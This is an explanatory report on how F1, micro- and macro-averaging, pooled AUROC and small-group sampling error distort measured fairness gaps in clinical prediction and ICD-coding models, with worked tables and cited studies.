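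Zhang et al. and Seyyed-Kalantari et al. both set their thresholds to maximise F1, so they report recall gaps at thresholds a hospital might never use. A model's recall gap depends on the threshold, so a hospital needs to measure it at the threshold it will use.

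## F1 gaps: why F1 differs between groups with the same error rates

Many studies compare groups by F1, alongside recall or in place of it. An F1 gap is one group's F1 minus another's, and like a recall gap it depends on the decision threshold. It also depends on prevalence, so F1 can differ between two groups even when the model has the same error rates in both.

### How prevalence enters the formula

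Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, rewrites the F1 formula, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), in terms of recall (r), specificity (s) and prevalence (p). As shares of all patients, true positives are rp, missed cases are (1 − r)p and false alarms are (1 − s)(1 − p). Putting these into the formula and simplifying gives:

F1 = 2rp / (p(1 + r) + (1 − s)(1 − p))

Suppose a model has 80% recall and 90% specificity in each of two groups of 1,000 patients, but the condition is four times as common in group 1.

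| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 5% |
| True positives | 160 | 40 |
| Missed cases | 40 | 10 |
| False alarms | 80 | 95 |
| Precision | 67% | 30% |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.43 |

The two groups have the same recall and the same false positive rate, so the F1 gap of 0.30 in the last row doesn't show that the model fails group 2. The gap comes entirely from precision, which is lower in group 2 because that group has fewer ill patients and more healthy patients who can be wrongly flagged.

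The low precision still matters in practice, because 70% of the flags in group 2 are false alarms and staff will spend more time for each true case they find. But closing the F1 gap would require lower error rates in group 2 than in group 1. With recall held at 80%, specificity in group 2 would have to rise to about 98%.

F1 can also change when researchers alter the make-up of a test set. Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection*, trained software to spot unusual cases in three public datasets, then added more and more positives to the test data. F1 rose even though the training data had not changed. A medical study could raise one group's F1 in the same way by taking that group's test patients from a specialist clinic, where the condition is common.

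### Equal F1, unequal recall

Differences in prevalence can also hide a recall gap. Suppose the model's recall in group 1 drops to 38.5%, with everything else as before.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 5% |
| True positives | 77 | 40 |
| Missed cases | 123 | 10 |
| False alarms | 80 | 95 |
| Recall | 38.5% | 80% |
| F1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The model now misses more than three in five cases in group 1 and one in five in group 2, yet the F1 gap is zero.

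Two groups with the same prevalence can have the same F1 but different error rates, because fewer false alarms can offset more missed cases. For example, two groups might each have 1,000 patients, 200 of them positive. If a model finds 160 of the positives in one group with 80 false alarms, and 120 in the other with 10 false alarms, its F1 is 0.73 in both, but its recall is 80% in the first and 60% in the second.

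Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) report a real pair of classifiers in *Balanced Accuracy* that comes close to this. Both were AI systems that checked chatbot responses for safety violations, tested on the same 1,000 examples. The classifier that missed more violations had a slightly higher F1 (0.47, with 57% recall) than the other (0.45, with 76% recall).

### What F1 leaves out

F1 doesn't count true negatives, so specificity can improve without changing F1. If a hospital added 1,000 plainly healthy patients to group 1 and the model flagged none of them, specificity would rise from 90% to 96% and F1 would stay at 0.73. Adding healthy patients lowers F1 only if the model flags some of them.

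F1 also depends on which outcome is called positive. A mortality model can be described as predicting death or survival, and its errors are the same either way. In the first example, F1 for the condition is 0.73 in group 1 and 0.43 in group 2. If patients without the condition are the positives, F1 is 0.92 in group 1 and 0.94 in group 2, so the gap shrinks to 0.02 and reverses. Swapping the labels only exchanges the values of recall and specificity. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, note that researchers have used F1 to evaluate the classification of tumours as benign or malignant, where both kinds of error are serious.

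The third problem is that F1 counts a missed case and a false alarm equally, whatever harm each does. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, show the consequences with four imaginary tests for a cancer that can become incurable if missed. Doctors in this example would accept 10 to 20 biopsies for each cancer found. The table applies the tests to 10,000 patients, of whom 2,000 have the cancer.

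| Recall | Specificity | Biopsies | Cancers missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 2,000 | 800 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 60% | 5,000 | 200 | 0.51 |
| 95% | 50% | 5,900 | 100 | 0.48 |
| 99% | 47% | 6,220 | 20 | 0.48 |

Using the last test instead of the first adds 4,220 biopsies and finds 780 more cancers. That is about 5 extra biopsies per extra cancer, well within what the doctors would accept. The last test is therefore the best of the four and the first is the worst, but the first has the highest F1.

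The F-beta score, a more general version of F1, gives recall more weight as β increases. Assel and Vickers found that β = 2 still ranked the tests in the wrong order. With β = 3, the ranking was correct at a prevalence of 20% but wrong at 12.5% for doctors who would accept at most 10 biopsies per cancer. A value of β that suits one group may therefore not suit another with a different prevalence. Few researchers change β. A PubMed search found 13,531 records for "F1 score" and 88 for "F2 score".

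### The threshold that maximises F1

Developers often choose the decision threshold that gives the highest F1, as Zhang and colleagues did for their models of clinical notes. Lipton and colleagues proved that if risk scores are calibrated, this threshold is half the highest F1 the model can reach. F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of flagged patients and actual positives. Flagging one more patient with risk *t* adds 2*t* to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if *t* is more than half the current F1.

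The best threshold for F1 is never above 0.5, and it is usually lower in a group where the condition is rarer, because F1 is lower there. In this invented example, the model is perfectly calibrated in both groups but gives only three different scores.

| Risk score | Group A: patients (positives) | Group B: patients (positives) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1,800 (1,080) | 20 (12) |
| 0.25 | 900 (225) | 80 (20) |
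| 0.01 | 6,300 (63) | 900 (9) |

The developer can flag only the patients at 0.60 or include those at 0.25 as well.

| | Flag 0.60 only | Flag 0.25 and above |
|---|---|---|
| F1, everyone | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| F1, group A | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| F1, group B | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Recall, group A | 79% | 95% |
| Recall, group B | 29% | 78% |

Tuning the threshold for F1 on all patients leads to the first option, because nine in ten patients belong to group A. The model then misses 71% of the cases in group B, compared with 22% under the second option. These extra misses come from a threshold that suits the majority, not from a problem with group B's scores.

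Setting a separate F1-maximising threshold for each group can also hide a model's failure in one of them. Lipton and colleagues proved that if a model gives everyone the same score, flagging everyone maximises F1. A recall of 100% in a group could therefore mean that the model can't separate patients who have the condition from those who don't. Flagging everyone gives an F1 of 0.33 at a prevalence of 20% and 0.10 at 5%, so two groups with these prevalences would have an F1 gap even if the model were useless in both.

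If the scores are not calibrated in each group, the best threshold can move the other way. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025), a study of credit-risk scores, found that the F1-maximising threshold rose as positives became rarer, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71. The scores had not been adjusted to the lower prevalence, so a given score stood for a smaller true risk. So a developer cannot tell whether a shared threshold is too high or too low for a small group without checking calibration in that group.

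### Proper measures

Statisticians call a performance measure "proper" if, on average, no model can do better on it than one that gives the correct probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues tested whether F1 is proper by simulating 2,000 datasets of 1,000 patients, with a prevalence of about 30% and a decision threshold of 10%. The model with the correct probabilities had an average F1 of 0.500. A distorted model, which pushed risks below the prevalence towards 0 and those above it towards 1, reached 0.563 because it flagged fewer people than a 10% threshold calls for.

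The same thing happened with a real model, ADNEX, which estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour, 23% more than ADNEX predicted. After the team corrected the risks, recall at a threshold of 10% rose from 95% to 98% and specificity fell from 64% to 42%. F1 dropped from 0.82 to 0.76, although net benefit, which weighs false alarms according to the threshold, stayed at 0.44. If a developer corrected underestimated risks in just one group, F1 could fall in that group in the same way, making the correction look harmful.

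The team also wanted each measure to have a clear purpose, either describing statistical performance alone or properly accounting for the harm of each kind of error. F1 does neither, because it leaves out true negatives and its weighting of errors has no connection to a medical decision. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the version of the paper published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, rated 32 measures and found that 17 had both properties, 14 had one, and only F1 had neither. Matos and colleagues' 2026 review of fairness metrics likewise advises against requiring equal F1 across groups.

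Recall isn't proper either, since a model can reach 100% by flagging everyone. Van Calster and colleagues accept recall as a descriptive measure if it is reported with specificity, and precision if it is reported with the share of unflagged patients who don't have the condition. They would use either pair only to supplement measures based on the risk score.

### Where F1 makes sense

The strongest case for F1 comes from text extraction, where software looks for every drug name or diagnosis in a clinical note. Li notes that F-scores are common in this work and in document search. Assel and Vickers use a formula from the scoring rules of a 1992 conference on extracting information from text.

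Extraction has no natural count of true negatives. Suppose a 200-word note contains 10 one-word drug names, and the software marks 11 words, 8 of them correctly. Counting each unmarked word that isn't a drug name as a true negative gives a specificity of 98.4%. But a drug name can be several words long, so one could instead count every possible run of words. The note has 20,100 runs, which gives a specificity of 99.99%. F1 is 0.76 either way. Van Calster and colleagues make no claims about tasks where true negatives are poorly defined, such as finding lesions in images.

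F1 can still differ between groups when the software's error rates are the same. Suppose the software finds 80% of drug names and makes one false alarm per note in both groups, but notes contain an average of 10 drug names in one group and 2 in the other. Calculated from the totals, F1 is 0.84 in the first group and 0.70 in the second. The number of drug names per note affects F1 here in the same way as prevalence. The case for F1 is also weaker when the task is to decide whether each note mentions a given diagnosis, because the notes that don't mention it can be counted.

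*A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* defends F1 for prediction models, arguing that accuracy and AUROC can look good when a condition is rare and the model misses many cases. Its example is a study of prenatal screening for trisomy, an extra chromosome, in which standard screening had high accuracy and AUROC despite poor recall. This is a good reason to report recall, but F1 also depends on prevalence. *Artificial Intelligence and Statistics*, a commentary on the same debate, points out that F1 therefore can't be compared directly between settings with different prevalence, and prevalence often differs between demographic groups.

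### What to report instead

The simplest remedy is to report precision, recall and prevalence for each group, from which readers can also calculate specificity. In the first example, recall is 80% in both groups, but precision is 67% in one and 30% in the other, which accounts for the F1 gap. Separate figures matter even more for a model that predicts many labels, because averaging F1 over several conditions adds further complications.

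Researchers who want one number can recompute F1 for every group at the same prevalence. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) shows how to do this without changing the test data. At a chosen prevalence *p*, precision is rp / (rp + (1 − s)(1 − p)), where *r* is recall and *s* is specificity, and F1 follows from precision and recall. The table gives the recomputed F1 for the examples above.

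| | F1 as measured | F1 at 5% | F1 at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates: group 1 (20% prevalence) | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Equal error rates: group 2 (5% prevalence) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Hidden recall gap: group 1 (20% prevalence) | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Hidden recall gap: group 2 (5% prevalence) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.73 |

At either prevalence, the false gap in the first example disappears and the hidden gap in the second appears. The hidden gap is 0.20 at 5% prevalence and 0.30 at 20%, so a study should report which prevalence it used.

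The choice of prevalence can even decide which group has the higher F1. The two models with an F1 of 0.73 at 20% prevalence had recalls of 80% and 60%. If those were one model's results in two groups, the group with 80% recall would have the higher F1 at 40% prevalence (0.82 against 0.74) and the lower F1 at 5% (0.43 against 0.65). Brabec and colleagues recommend plotting F1 over a range of prevalences, which would show such a reversal.

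Recomputing F1 also assumes that recall and specificity stay the same at the new prevalence. They may not, because a condition that is more common in one group may also be more severe or more advanced in that group, and so easier to detect.

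## Micro-averages and macro-averages: how pooled scores hide small groups

Researchers can combine results from several groups or diagnoses into one score in two main ways. A micro-average adds up the true positives, missed cases and false alarms and computes the score from the totals. A macro-average computes a separate score for each group or diagnosis and takes their unweighted mean. Combining patients from different groups and combining diagnoses are separate choices, and each causes its own problems.

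### Pooling patients from different groups

Suppose a model serves a large group with 1,800 positives and a small one with 200.

| | True positives | Missed cases | False alarms | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 1,440 | 360 | 360 | 80% | 0.80 |
| Small group | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Micro-average | 1,540 | 460 | 460 | 77% | 0.77 |
| Macro-average | | | | 65% | 0.65 |

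The micro-average is close to the large group's score because pooled recall is a weighted mean of the groups' recalls. If group 1 has P₁ positives and recall r₁, the model finds r₁P₁ of them, and likewise for group 2, so:

Pooled recall = (r₁P₁ + r₂P₂) / (P₁ + P₂)

Pooled recall weights each group by its share of the positives. The small group has a tenth of them, so a 10-point fall in its recall lowers pooled recall by only one point.

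F1 works the same way with a different weight. Let D stand for the denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN. In each group, 2TP equals F1 times D, and adding up the groups gives:

Pooled F1 = (F1₁D₁ + F1₂D₂) / (D₁ + D₂)

D also equals the number of flagged patients plus the number of positives, because true positives count in both. A group's weight therefore depends partly on how many of its patients the model flags, so a rarely flagged group counts for less. The next table shows what happens if the model stops finding any cases in the small group.

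| In the small group, the model... | Micro recall | Micro-F1 | Macro recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| finds 100 of 200 cases, with 100 false alarms | 77% | 0.77 | 65% | 0.65 |
| flags 200 patients, all wrongly | 72% | 0.72 | 40% | 0.40 |
| flags nobody | 72% | 0.76 | 40% | 0.40 |

A model that predicts no positives in the small group loses only 0.01 in micro-F1, because the group's weight in the pooled score halves when its F1 falls to zero. Micro recall falls by 5 points, which is also easy to overlook.

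The ICU test by Al Noman and colleagues, described earlier, shows the same effect at a real hospital. Of the 494 patients who died, 41 were Black, and the network flagged 33 of those 41. If it had missed all 41, overall recall would have fallen by less than 7 points.

The figure for Black patients is an average of smaller groups. Al Noman and colleagues found a recall of 94% for Black women on Medicare (17 of 18 deaths) and 40% for Black women in the "Other" insurance category (2 of 5). They concluded that the overall figure for Black patients can hide very different errors, but five deaths are weak evidence that it did so here. The false alarm rates are based on more patients, but the difference between them could also be due to chance. The model falsely flagged 11 of 95 survivors in the first group and 19 of 101 in the second.

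### Pooling diagnoses

The other kind of pooling matters most in automated diagnosis coding. Hospitals assign each stay a set of codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and software can suggest them by reading the discharge summary, the note a doctor writes when a patient leaves. Each code is a separate yes-or-no prediction with its own true positives, missed cases and false alarms. Micro-F1 adds these counts across all codes and computes one F1 score from the totals, while macro-F1 computes an F1 score for each code and averages them.

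Common codes dominate micro-F1. In a Boston dataset of the 100 most frequent codes, the most common code appeared in 39% of summaries and the rarest in 2%, so the most common had about 18 times as many positives. Larger code sets include much rarer diagnoses. *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026) tests a way of generating codes with language models on a MIMIC-IV dataset with 16,155 codes and 122,304 documents. The paper uses micro-F1 as its primary measure and adds macro-F1 to reflect performance on individual codes. *A Systematic Literature Review of Automated ICD Coding and Classification Systems* (2021) had already found that most studies reported micro-F1, with macro-F1 the next most common.

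When each case has exactly one label, such as "died" or "survived", micro-F1 equals accuracy. Every wrong answer is both a missed case for the true label and a false alarm for the predicted one, so a model that gets C cases right and E wrong has a micro-F1 of 2C / (2C + E + E), or C / (C + E). Baygin and colleagues note this, and also that macro-averaged recall equals balanced accuracy, which is the mean of recall and specificity when there are two labels.

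In the first section's mortality example, a model that flagged nobody was 90% accurate, so its micro-F1 is also 0.90. Its F1 is 0 for death and 0.95 for survival, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.47. In ICD coding, accuracy and micro-F1 differ because the software can assign too many or too few codes.

### When groups have different diagnoses

Micro-F1 can differ between two groups even if F1 is the same in both for every code. Suppose a model has an F1 of 0.90 on code X and 0.40 on code Y in both groups. Group A mostly has code X, and group B has a more even mix. Micro-F1 again weights each code's F1 by 2TP + FP + FN.

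| | Weight of code X | Weight of code Y | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 10% | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Group B | 50% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The micro-F1 gap of 0.20 comes entirely from the mix of codes. Even if the model did better in group B on both codes, with an F1 of 0.95 on X and 0.45 on Y, group B's micro-F1 would be 0.70, still below group A's 0.85.

The gap still affects patients, because more of group B's diagnoses are ones the model handles badly, so the software will make more mistakes in their records. But the remedy is to improve the model's performance on code Y for everyone, and adding more group B patients to the training data would help only if it did that. To tell whether a gap comes from the mix of diagnoses or from worse performance on the same codes, a researcher can calculate micro-F1 for both groups with the same code weights. With the weights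 for all patients together, 70% for X and 30% for Y, micro-F1 is 0.75 in each group and the gap disappears.

Macro-F1 gives each code the same weight in both groups, which removes this distortion but not the effect of prevalence on each code's own F1.

### Results by gender and ethnicity

Jones, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported both averages for each group in *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models*. They used about 332,000 discharge summaries from the Boston hospital, 80% for training and 10% for testing, and had three language models predict the 100 most common codes. GatorTron and ClinicalBERT could take in only 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of each summary, while Clinical Longformer could take in 4,096. The table gives F1 in percent for two of the models.

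| | GatorTron micro-F1 | GatorTron macro-F1 | Longformer micro-F1 | Longformer macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 60.4 | 46.2 | 70.8 | 60.5 |
| Men | 60.3 | 45.3 | 70.5 | 59.8 |
| Women | 60.4 | 44.9 | 71.1 | 59.2 |
| White | 60.5 | 45.8 | 70.8 | 60.3 |
| Black | 61.0 | 46.4 | 71.4 | 60.4 |
| Hispanic | 60.3 | 46.1 | 71.0 | 60.5 |
| Asian | 58.7 | 45.6 | 70.5 | 59.8 |
| Other or not reported | 58.7 | 46.1 | 69.2 | 59.5 |

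The gaps are small and depend on which average is used. In both models, women have a slightly higher micro-F1 than men but a lower macro-F1. GatorTron's micro-F1 is 1.7 points lower for Asian than for White patients, but its macro-F1 is only 0.2 points lower. Differences in diagnoses could explain that pattern. For example, Asian women had an average of 3.9 of the 100 codes per summary, compared with 5.6 for White women. But ClinicalBERT's gap is 2.6 points on micro-F1 and 1.9 on macro-F1, so the mix of codes is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

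Jones and colleagues also measured how far each group's mix of codes was from the mix in the whole test set. Across groups defined by gender, age, ethnicity and insurance, Clinical Longformer had lower scores for groups with more unusual mixes (a correlation of −0.81 with micro-F1 and −0.97 with macro-F1). A group's share of the test data had no significant correlation with either score. Age probably accounts for much of the link between unusual mixes and low scores, because patients aged 18 to 29 had by far the most unusual mix and the lowest scores. Across the ten combinations of ethnicity and gender, neither correlation was significant. The study is therefore good evidence that unusual diagnoses lower scores for young patients, but weak evidence that they explain gaps by gender or ethnicity.

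The paper's summary figures can overstate the gaps between groups because they add up how far each group's score is from the score for all patients. For GatorTron and gender, this total is 0.12 points for micro-F1 and 2.18 for macro-F1, but men and women differ by only 0.5 points on macro-F1. The macro-F1 total is larger than that gap because macro-F1 for all patients is higher than for either sex. The 18-fold difference between the two totals therefore doesn't show how much of a gender gap micro-averaging hid.

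Macro-F1 can be higher for all patients together than for either men or women, because the two groups can carry different weight in each code's F1. For example, a model might predict two codes, one for an enlarged prostate and one for endometriosis, a disease of the tissue that lines the womb. Suppose it has an F1 of 0.80 on each code among the patients who can have the condition and never assigns either code to anyone else. If the software sets F1 to 0 for a code with no cases and no flags, macro-F1 is 0.40 for men, 0.40 for women and 0.80 for everyone together. A code that is rarer in one sex can have a similar but milder effect. A macro-F1 gap should therefore compare the groups with each other, not with the pooled score, and preferably only on codes that occur reasonably often in both.

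*Can large language models be privacy preserving and fair medical coders?* (2024) reports larger gaps. It compares coding models trained with and without differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what a model can reveal about any one patient. Without the noise, GatorTron's F1 was 74% for men, 73% for women and 74% for most ethnic groups. With it, F1 fell to 29% for men and 25% for women, and to 29% for White, 25% for Black and Hispanic and 22% for Asian patients. A hospital would be unlikely to use a model with scores this low. A second model, Meditron, also did much worse with the noise, but its F1 stayed within 30% to 32% across the four ethnic groups. F1 for each code would show whether the noise hurt GatorTron most on codes that are more common among women and Asian patients.

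Both studies tested models that are far weaker than current ones, so the sizes of these gaps may have changed since 2024.

### What macro-averaging costs

Macro-averages give small groups the same weight as large ones. This keeps the small groups' results from being hidden, but it also means that random variation in a small group can change the average substantially. If the small group in the first example had 5 positives instead of 200, finding one more of them would raise macro recall by 10 points and micro recall by less than 0.1 points.

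A group can also have no score. *An Extensive Data Processing Pipeline for MIMIC-IV* (2022) includes a fairness report for a neural network that predicts deaths outside intensive care. Recall is 0% for Asian and African American patients and undefined for American Indian patients, because the test data contained no deaths in that group. A macro-average needs a rule for such cases. If two groups have recalls of 80% and 60% and a third has no positives, leaving out the third group gives a macro-average of 70%, while counting it as zero gives 47%. With thousands of codes, many of which may have few or no cases in a given group, this choice can affect the macro-average more than any real difference between groups.

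Two different formulas share the name "macro-F1". Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, call them "averaged F1" and "F1 of averages". Averaged F1 is the plain mean of the per-label F1 scores, as used so far in this section. F1 of averages is the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, each averaged over all labels. The 2021 review of ICD coding defines macro-F1 as F1 of averages, while Baygin and colleagues define it as averaged F1, so macro-F1 scores from different papers may not be comparable.

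Opitz and Burst proved that the second formula never gives a lower score than the first and that the difference can approach 0.5. In one of their examples, a classifier sorts 10,200 cases into two classes and gets only 200 right. It puts nearly everything in the rare class, so the rare class has near-zero precision and perfect recall, while the common class has perfect precision and near-zero recall. F1 is 0.02 for each class, so the first formula gives 0.02, but the second gives 0.50.

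The choice can also reverse a gap between groups, as in this invented example with two codes.

| | Code X: precision / recall | Code Y: precision / recall | Mean of F1 scores | F1 of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55% / 55% | 55% / 55% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Group B | 90% / 30% | 30% / 90% | 0.45 | 0.60 |

In group B, the model misses most cases of X and assigns Y far too often, yet the second formula gives group B the higher score. Opitz and Burst recommend the first formula and ask researchers to say which one they used.

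### Scores that group values cannot rebuild

Statisticians call a measure collapsible if its overall value is a weighted average of its values in the subgroups. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) gives this definition for measures of treatment effects, but it also applies to performance scores. Several common scores are collapsible, but their weights differ.

| Score | Weight of each group |
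|---|---|
| Recall | Positives |
| Specificity | Patients without the condition |
| Precision | Flagged patients |
| Accuracy | All patients |
| F1 | Flagged patients plus positives |

For these scores, the overall figure always lies between those of the best and worst groups. Pooled AUROC can fall outside that range because AUROC compares pairs of patients, and pooling creates pairs that no single group contains. Suppose two groups have 100 patients each, with 80 ill patients in group A and 20 in group B. A model predicts a risk of 0.8 for everyone in group A and 0.2 for everyone in group B. These predictions don't separate ill patients from healthy ones within either group, so AUROC is 0.5 in both. Pooled AUROC is 0.80, because most of the pairs compare an ill patient from group A with a healthy patient from group B.

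Pooling can also lower AUROC. Suppose positive patients score 0.9 and healthy patients 0.6 in group A, while in group B they score 0.4 and 0.1. AUROC is 1 in each group, but every positive patient in group B ranks below every healthy patient in group A. If there are equal numbers of all four kinds of patient, pooled AUROC is 0.75. If group B had the same scores as group A, pooled AUROC would be 1, although the AUROC within each group would be unchanged. Pooled AUROC therefore can't be calculated as a weighted average of the group AUROCs.

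The AUROC within each group doesn't measure how patients rank across groups. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes a measure that does, called xAUC, which is the probability that a random positive from one group ranks above a random negative from another. With two groups, the pooled AUROC is the mean of the two within-group AUROCs and the two xAUCs, weighted by the number of positive-negative pairs in each.

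Micro-averaging AUROC over diagnoses has the same flaw. Suppose one code applies to 40% of patients and another to 2%, and a model gives every patient a risk of 0.40 for the first and 0.02 for the second. These predictions don't distinguish between patients, but the model's micro-averaged AUROC is 0.79.

Some scores calculated from flags are not collapsible either. If the model in the first AUROC example flags everyone in group A and nobody in group B, balanced accuracy is 50% in each group but 80% overall. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0 in each group but 0.6 overall. Unlike AUROC, these scores can be recomputed exactly from each group's four counts.

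### What to publish

A study should publish each group's true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives at the threshold the hospital will use. Readers can use these counts to calculate the micro-average, the macro-average and every other score based on the model's flags. Each group's recall and F1 alone are not enough, because they omit the counts needed to weight the groups in a micro-average.

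Reporting on a model that predicts many diagnoses requires the same four counts for every combination of group and code. For 100 codes, two genders and five ethnic categories, that is 1,000 rows, which fits in a data file. With that file, a reader could check how much of a micro-F1 gap comes from differences in the groups' mix of diagnoses.

Any average in the paper itself should have a note on whether it is taken over groups or codes, which formula it uses, and how it treats groups or codes with no positives. For example, in the paper by Jones and colleagues, GatorTron's overall precision and recall are 65.6% and 46.9%, which combine to an F1 of 54.7%, but the same table gives a micro-F1 of 60.4%. The precision and recall must therefore come from a different average, which is not labeled in the table.

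AUROC needs its own table that gives the value within each group, the xAUC for each pair of groups in both directions, and the numbers of positives and negatives.

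## Small groups and chance: how certain a measured gap is

With each group's four counts, readers can also work out how much of a gap might be due to chance. Recall is calculated only from positives, so its precision depends on how many positives a group has, not on how many patients. If a model finds a share *r* of a group's *P* positives, the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in that share, is:

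√(r(1 − r) / P)

Halving the error takes four times as many positives.

The effect is large in the Boston data. In *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) used 2,591 patients from MIMIC-III to test models that predict death in hospital. About 13% of patients in this task died. The table assumes that every group had this death rate and that a model found 70% of the deaths in each.

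| Group | Patients | Expected deaths | 95% interval for a recall of 70% | Smallest detectable gap from White patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,860 | 242 | 64% to 75% | |
| Black | 226 | 29 | 52% to 84% | 25 points |
| Hispanic | 84 | 11 | 41% to 89% | 40 points |
| Asian | 49 | 6 | 33% to 92% | 53 points |

Six Asian patients died, so detecting one more or one fewer of these deaths changes recall by 17 percentage points. The intervals use Wilson's formula, which suits small groups because it keeps the limits between 0% and 100%.

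A gap counts as detectable here if a test at the usual 5% significance level would have an 80% chance of finding it (80% power). The smallest detectable gap in recall is roughly 2.8 × √(r(1 − r)(1/P₁ + 1/P₂)), where r is recall and P₁ and P₂ are the numbers of positives in the two groups. It depends mostly on the group with fewer positives. Even with unlimited White patients, the smallest detectable gap between Black and White patients would only fall from 25 points to 24.

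Gender gaps are easier to measure because both groups are large. The test set had 1,438 men, of whom roughly 187 died, and 1,153 women, of whom roughly 150 died, so the smallest detectable gap is about 14 points.

Detecting a difference between recalls of 80% and 70% with 80% power requires about 290 positives in each group. At a death rate of 13%, that means about 2,200 patients per group, which is 45 times the number of Asian patients in this test set.

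### Training the same model a thousand times

Chance affects the training of the model as well as the selection of test patients. Amir and colleagues started from ClinicalBERT, a language model already trained on medical text, and trained it further to predict death from the notes of a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. They also trained it to recognise 25 conditions, such as shock and kidney failure. This training involves random choices, including the starting values of some parameters and the order in which the model processes the training patients, which are determined by numbers called random seeds. The team repeated the training with 1,000 pairs of seeds, one for the starting values and one for the order, and left everything else unchanged.

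For each pair, they compared each group's AUROC with the AUROC for all patients. The differences varied widely from seed to seed, most of all in the smaller ethnic groups. As a developer would, the team then picked the model with the best overall AUROC on validation data (patients set aside for choosing between models). They also kept every model within 0.01 of that score. Although these models were nearly equal overall, some had very different results for the same group on the test data. Choosing by overall score did help somewhat, because the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups was smaller among these models than among all the runs.

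Amir and colleagues tried three rules for choosing the fairest of these near-equal models, such as picking the seed with the smallest average difference between groups on the validation data. None brought a statistically significant improvement. In most tasks, a model's fairness on the validation data had little or no correlation with its fairness on the test data. The validation set for the mortality task had only 62 Asian patients, with about eight expected deaths, so a model could look fair there by luck.

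The team reduced every group in the test set to the size of the smallest to see how much of the variation came from group size. Results for White patients then varied about as much as those for the other groups, so much of the instability in minority groups came from testing on few patients. The models may still have served some groups worse than others, because the same noise could hide a real gap.

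The seed also affected how many gaps were statistically significant. Amir and colleagues used 100 seeds to repeat about half of the 57 tasks from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 study of clinical notes. On average, 3.0 tasks had a significant recall gap between men and women (standard deviation 1.2). An average of 68% of those gaps favoured men, but the standard deviation was 25 percentage points, so the direction was unstable. The direction was steadier for Hispanic patients. On average, 5.1 tasks had a significant gap, and only 8% of those gaps favoured Hispanic patients (standard deviation 11 percentage points). A pattern that holds across 100 seeds is better evidence than one from a single run, although every run used the same test patients.

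### What makes training unstable

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, looked for the source of this variation. They trained small neural networks on US census data and photographs of celebrities, and averaged the gaps between men and women in recall and false alarm rate. They trained 50 networks with both the starting values and the data order changing, 50 with only the starting values changing and 50 with only the data order changing. Changing only the order produced about as much variation in the gap as changing both, while changing only the starting values produced far less.

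The order of the training data matters because a network's gap depends heavily on the last examples it processed. Within a single training run, the gap fluctuated from one pass through the data to the next, while the overall F1 score stayed fairly stable. Predictions for under-represented groups changed the most. Ganesh and colleagues suggest measuring the variation between passes in one run as a substitute for many runs, which would take more computation. They also showed that someone who controls the data order can widen or narrow the gap in a single pass, with little effect on overall performance. None of their data were clinical, but the clinical models were trained in a similar way.

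Which kinds of chance matter depends on the question. A hospital that has bought a finished model needs to know how that model performs, so the uncertainty comes from which patients are in the test set. A researcher who says that a training method produces a gap also needs to show that the gap persists across random seeds.

### Why "best minus worst" is too large

Lum and colleagues found that single-number measures of a gap are biased upward, and this also affects comparisons between the best-served and worst-served groups. Suppose the mortality model truly has a recall of 70% in every group. With 11 Hispanic and 6 Asian deaths, measured recall in those two groups would still differ by about 19 points on average. The average gap between the best and worst of all four groups would be at least that large, even though the true gap is zero.

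Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups, and the upward bias in the measured gap grew with the number of groups. A study that compares gaps by gender and by ethnicity can therefore find a larger ethnic gap simply because there are more ethnic groups and some are small.

Their correction uses the variance of the groups' scores, which is the sum of the squared distances from the mean divided by the number of groups minus one. On average, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the mean of the groups' squared standard errors, so subtracting that mean removes the bias. In this invented example, the groups have the same numbers of deaths as in the first table.

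| Group | Deaths found | Measured recall | Squared standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 169 of 242 | 70% | 0.0009 |
| Black | 17 of 29 | 59% | 0.0084 |
| Hispanic | 9 of 11 | 82% | 0.0135 |
| Asian | 3 of 6 | 50% | 0.0417 |

The best-minus-worst gap is 32 points. The variance of the four recalls is 0.0191, a standard deviation of about 14 points. Subtracting the mean squared standard error, 0.0161, leaves 0.0030, a standard deviation of about 5 points. Most of the apparent difference between the groups is therefore what chance would produce. If the subtraction gives a negative number, Lum and colleagues set the result to zero.

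### The bootstrap and its failures

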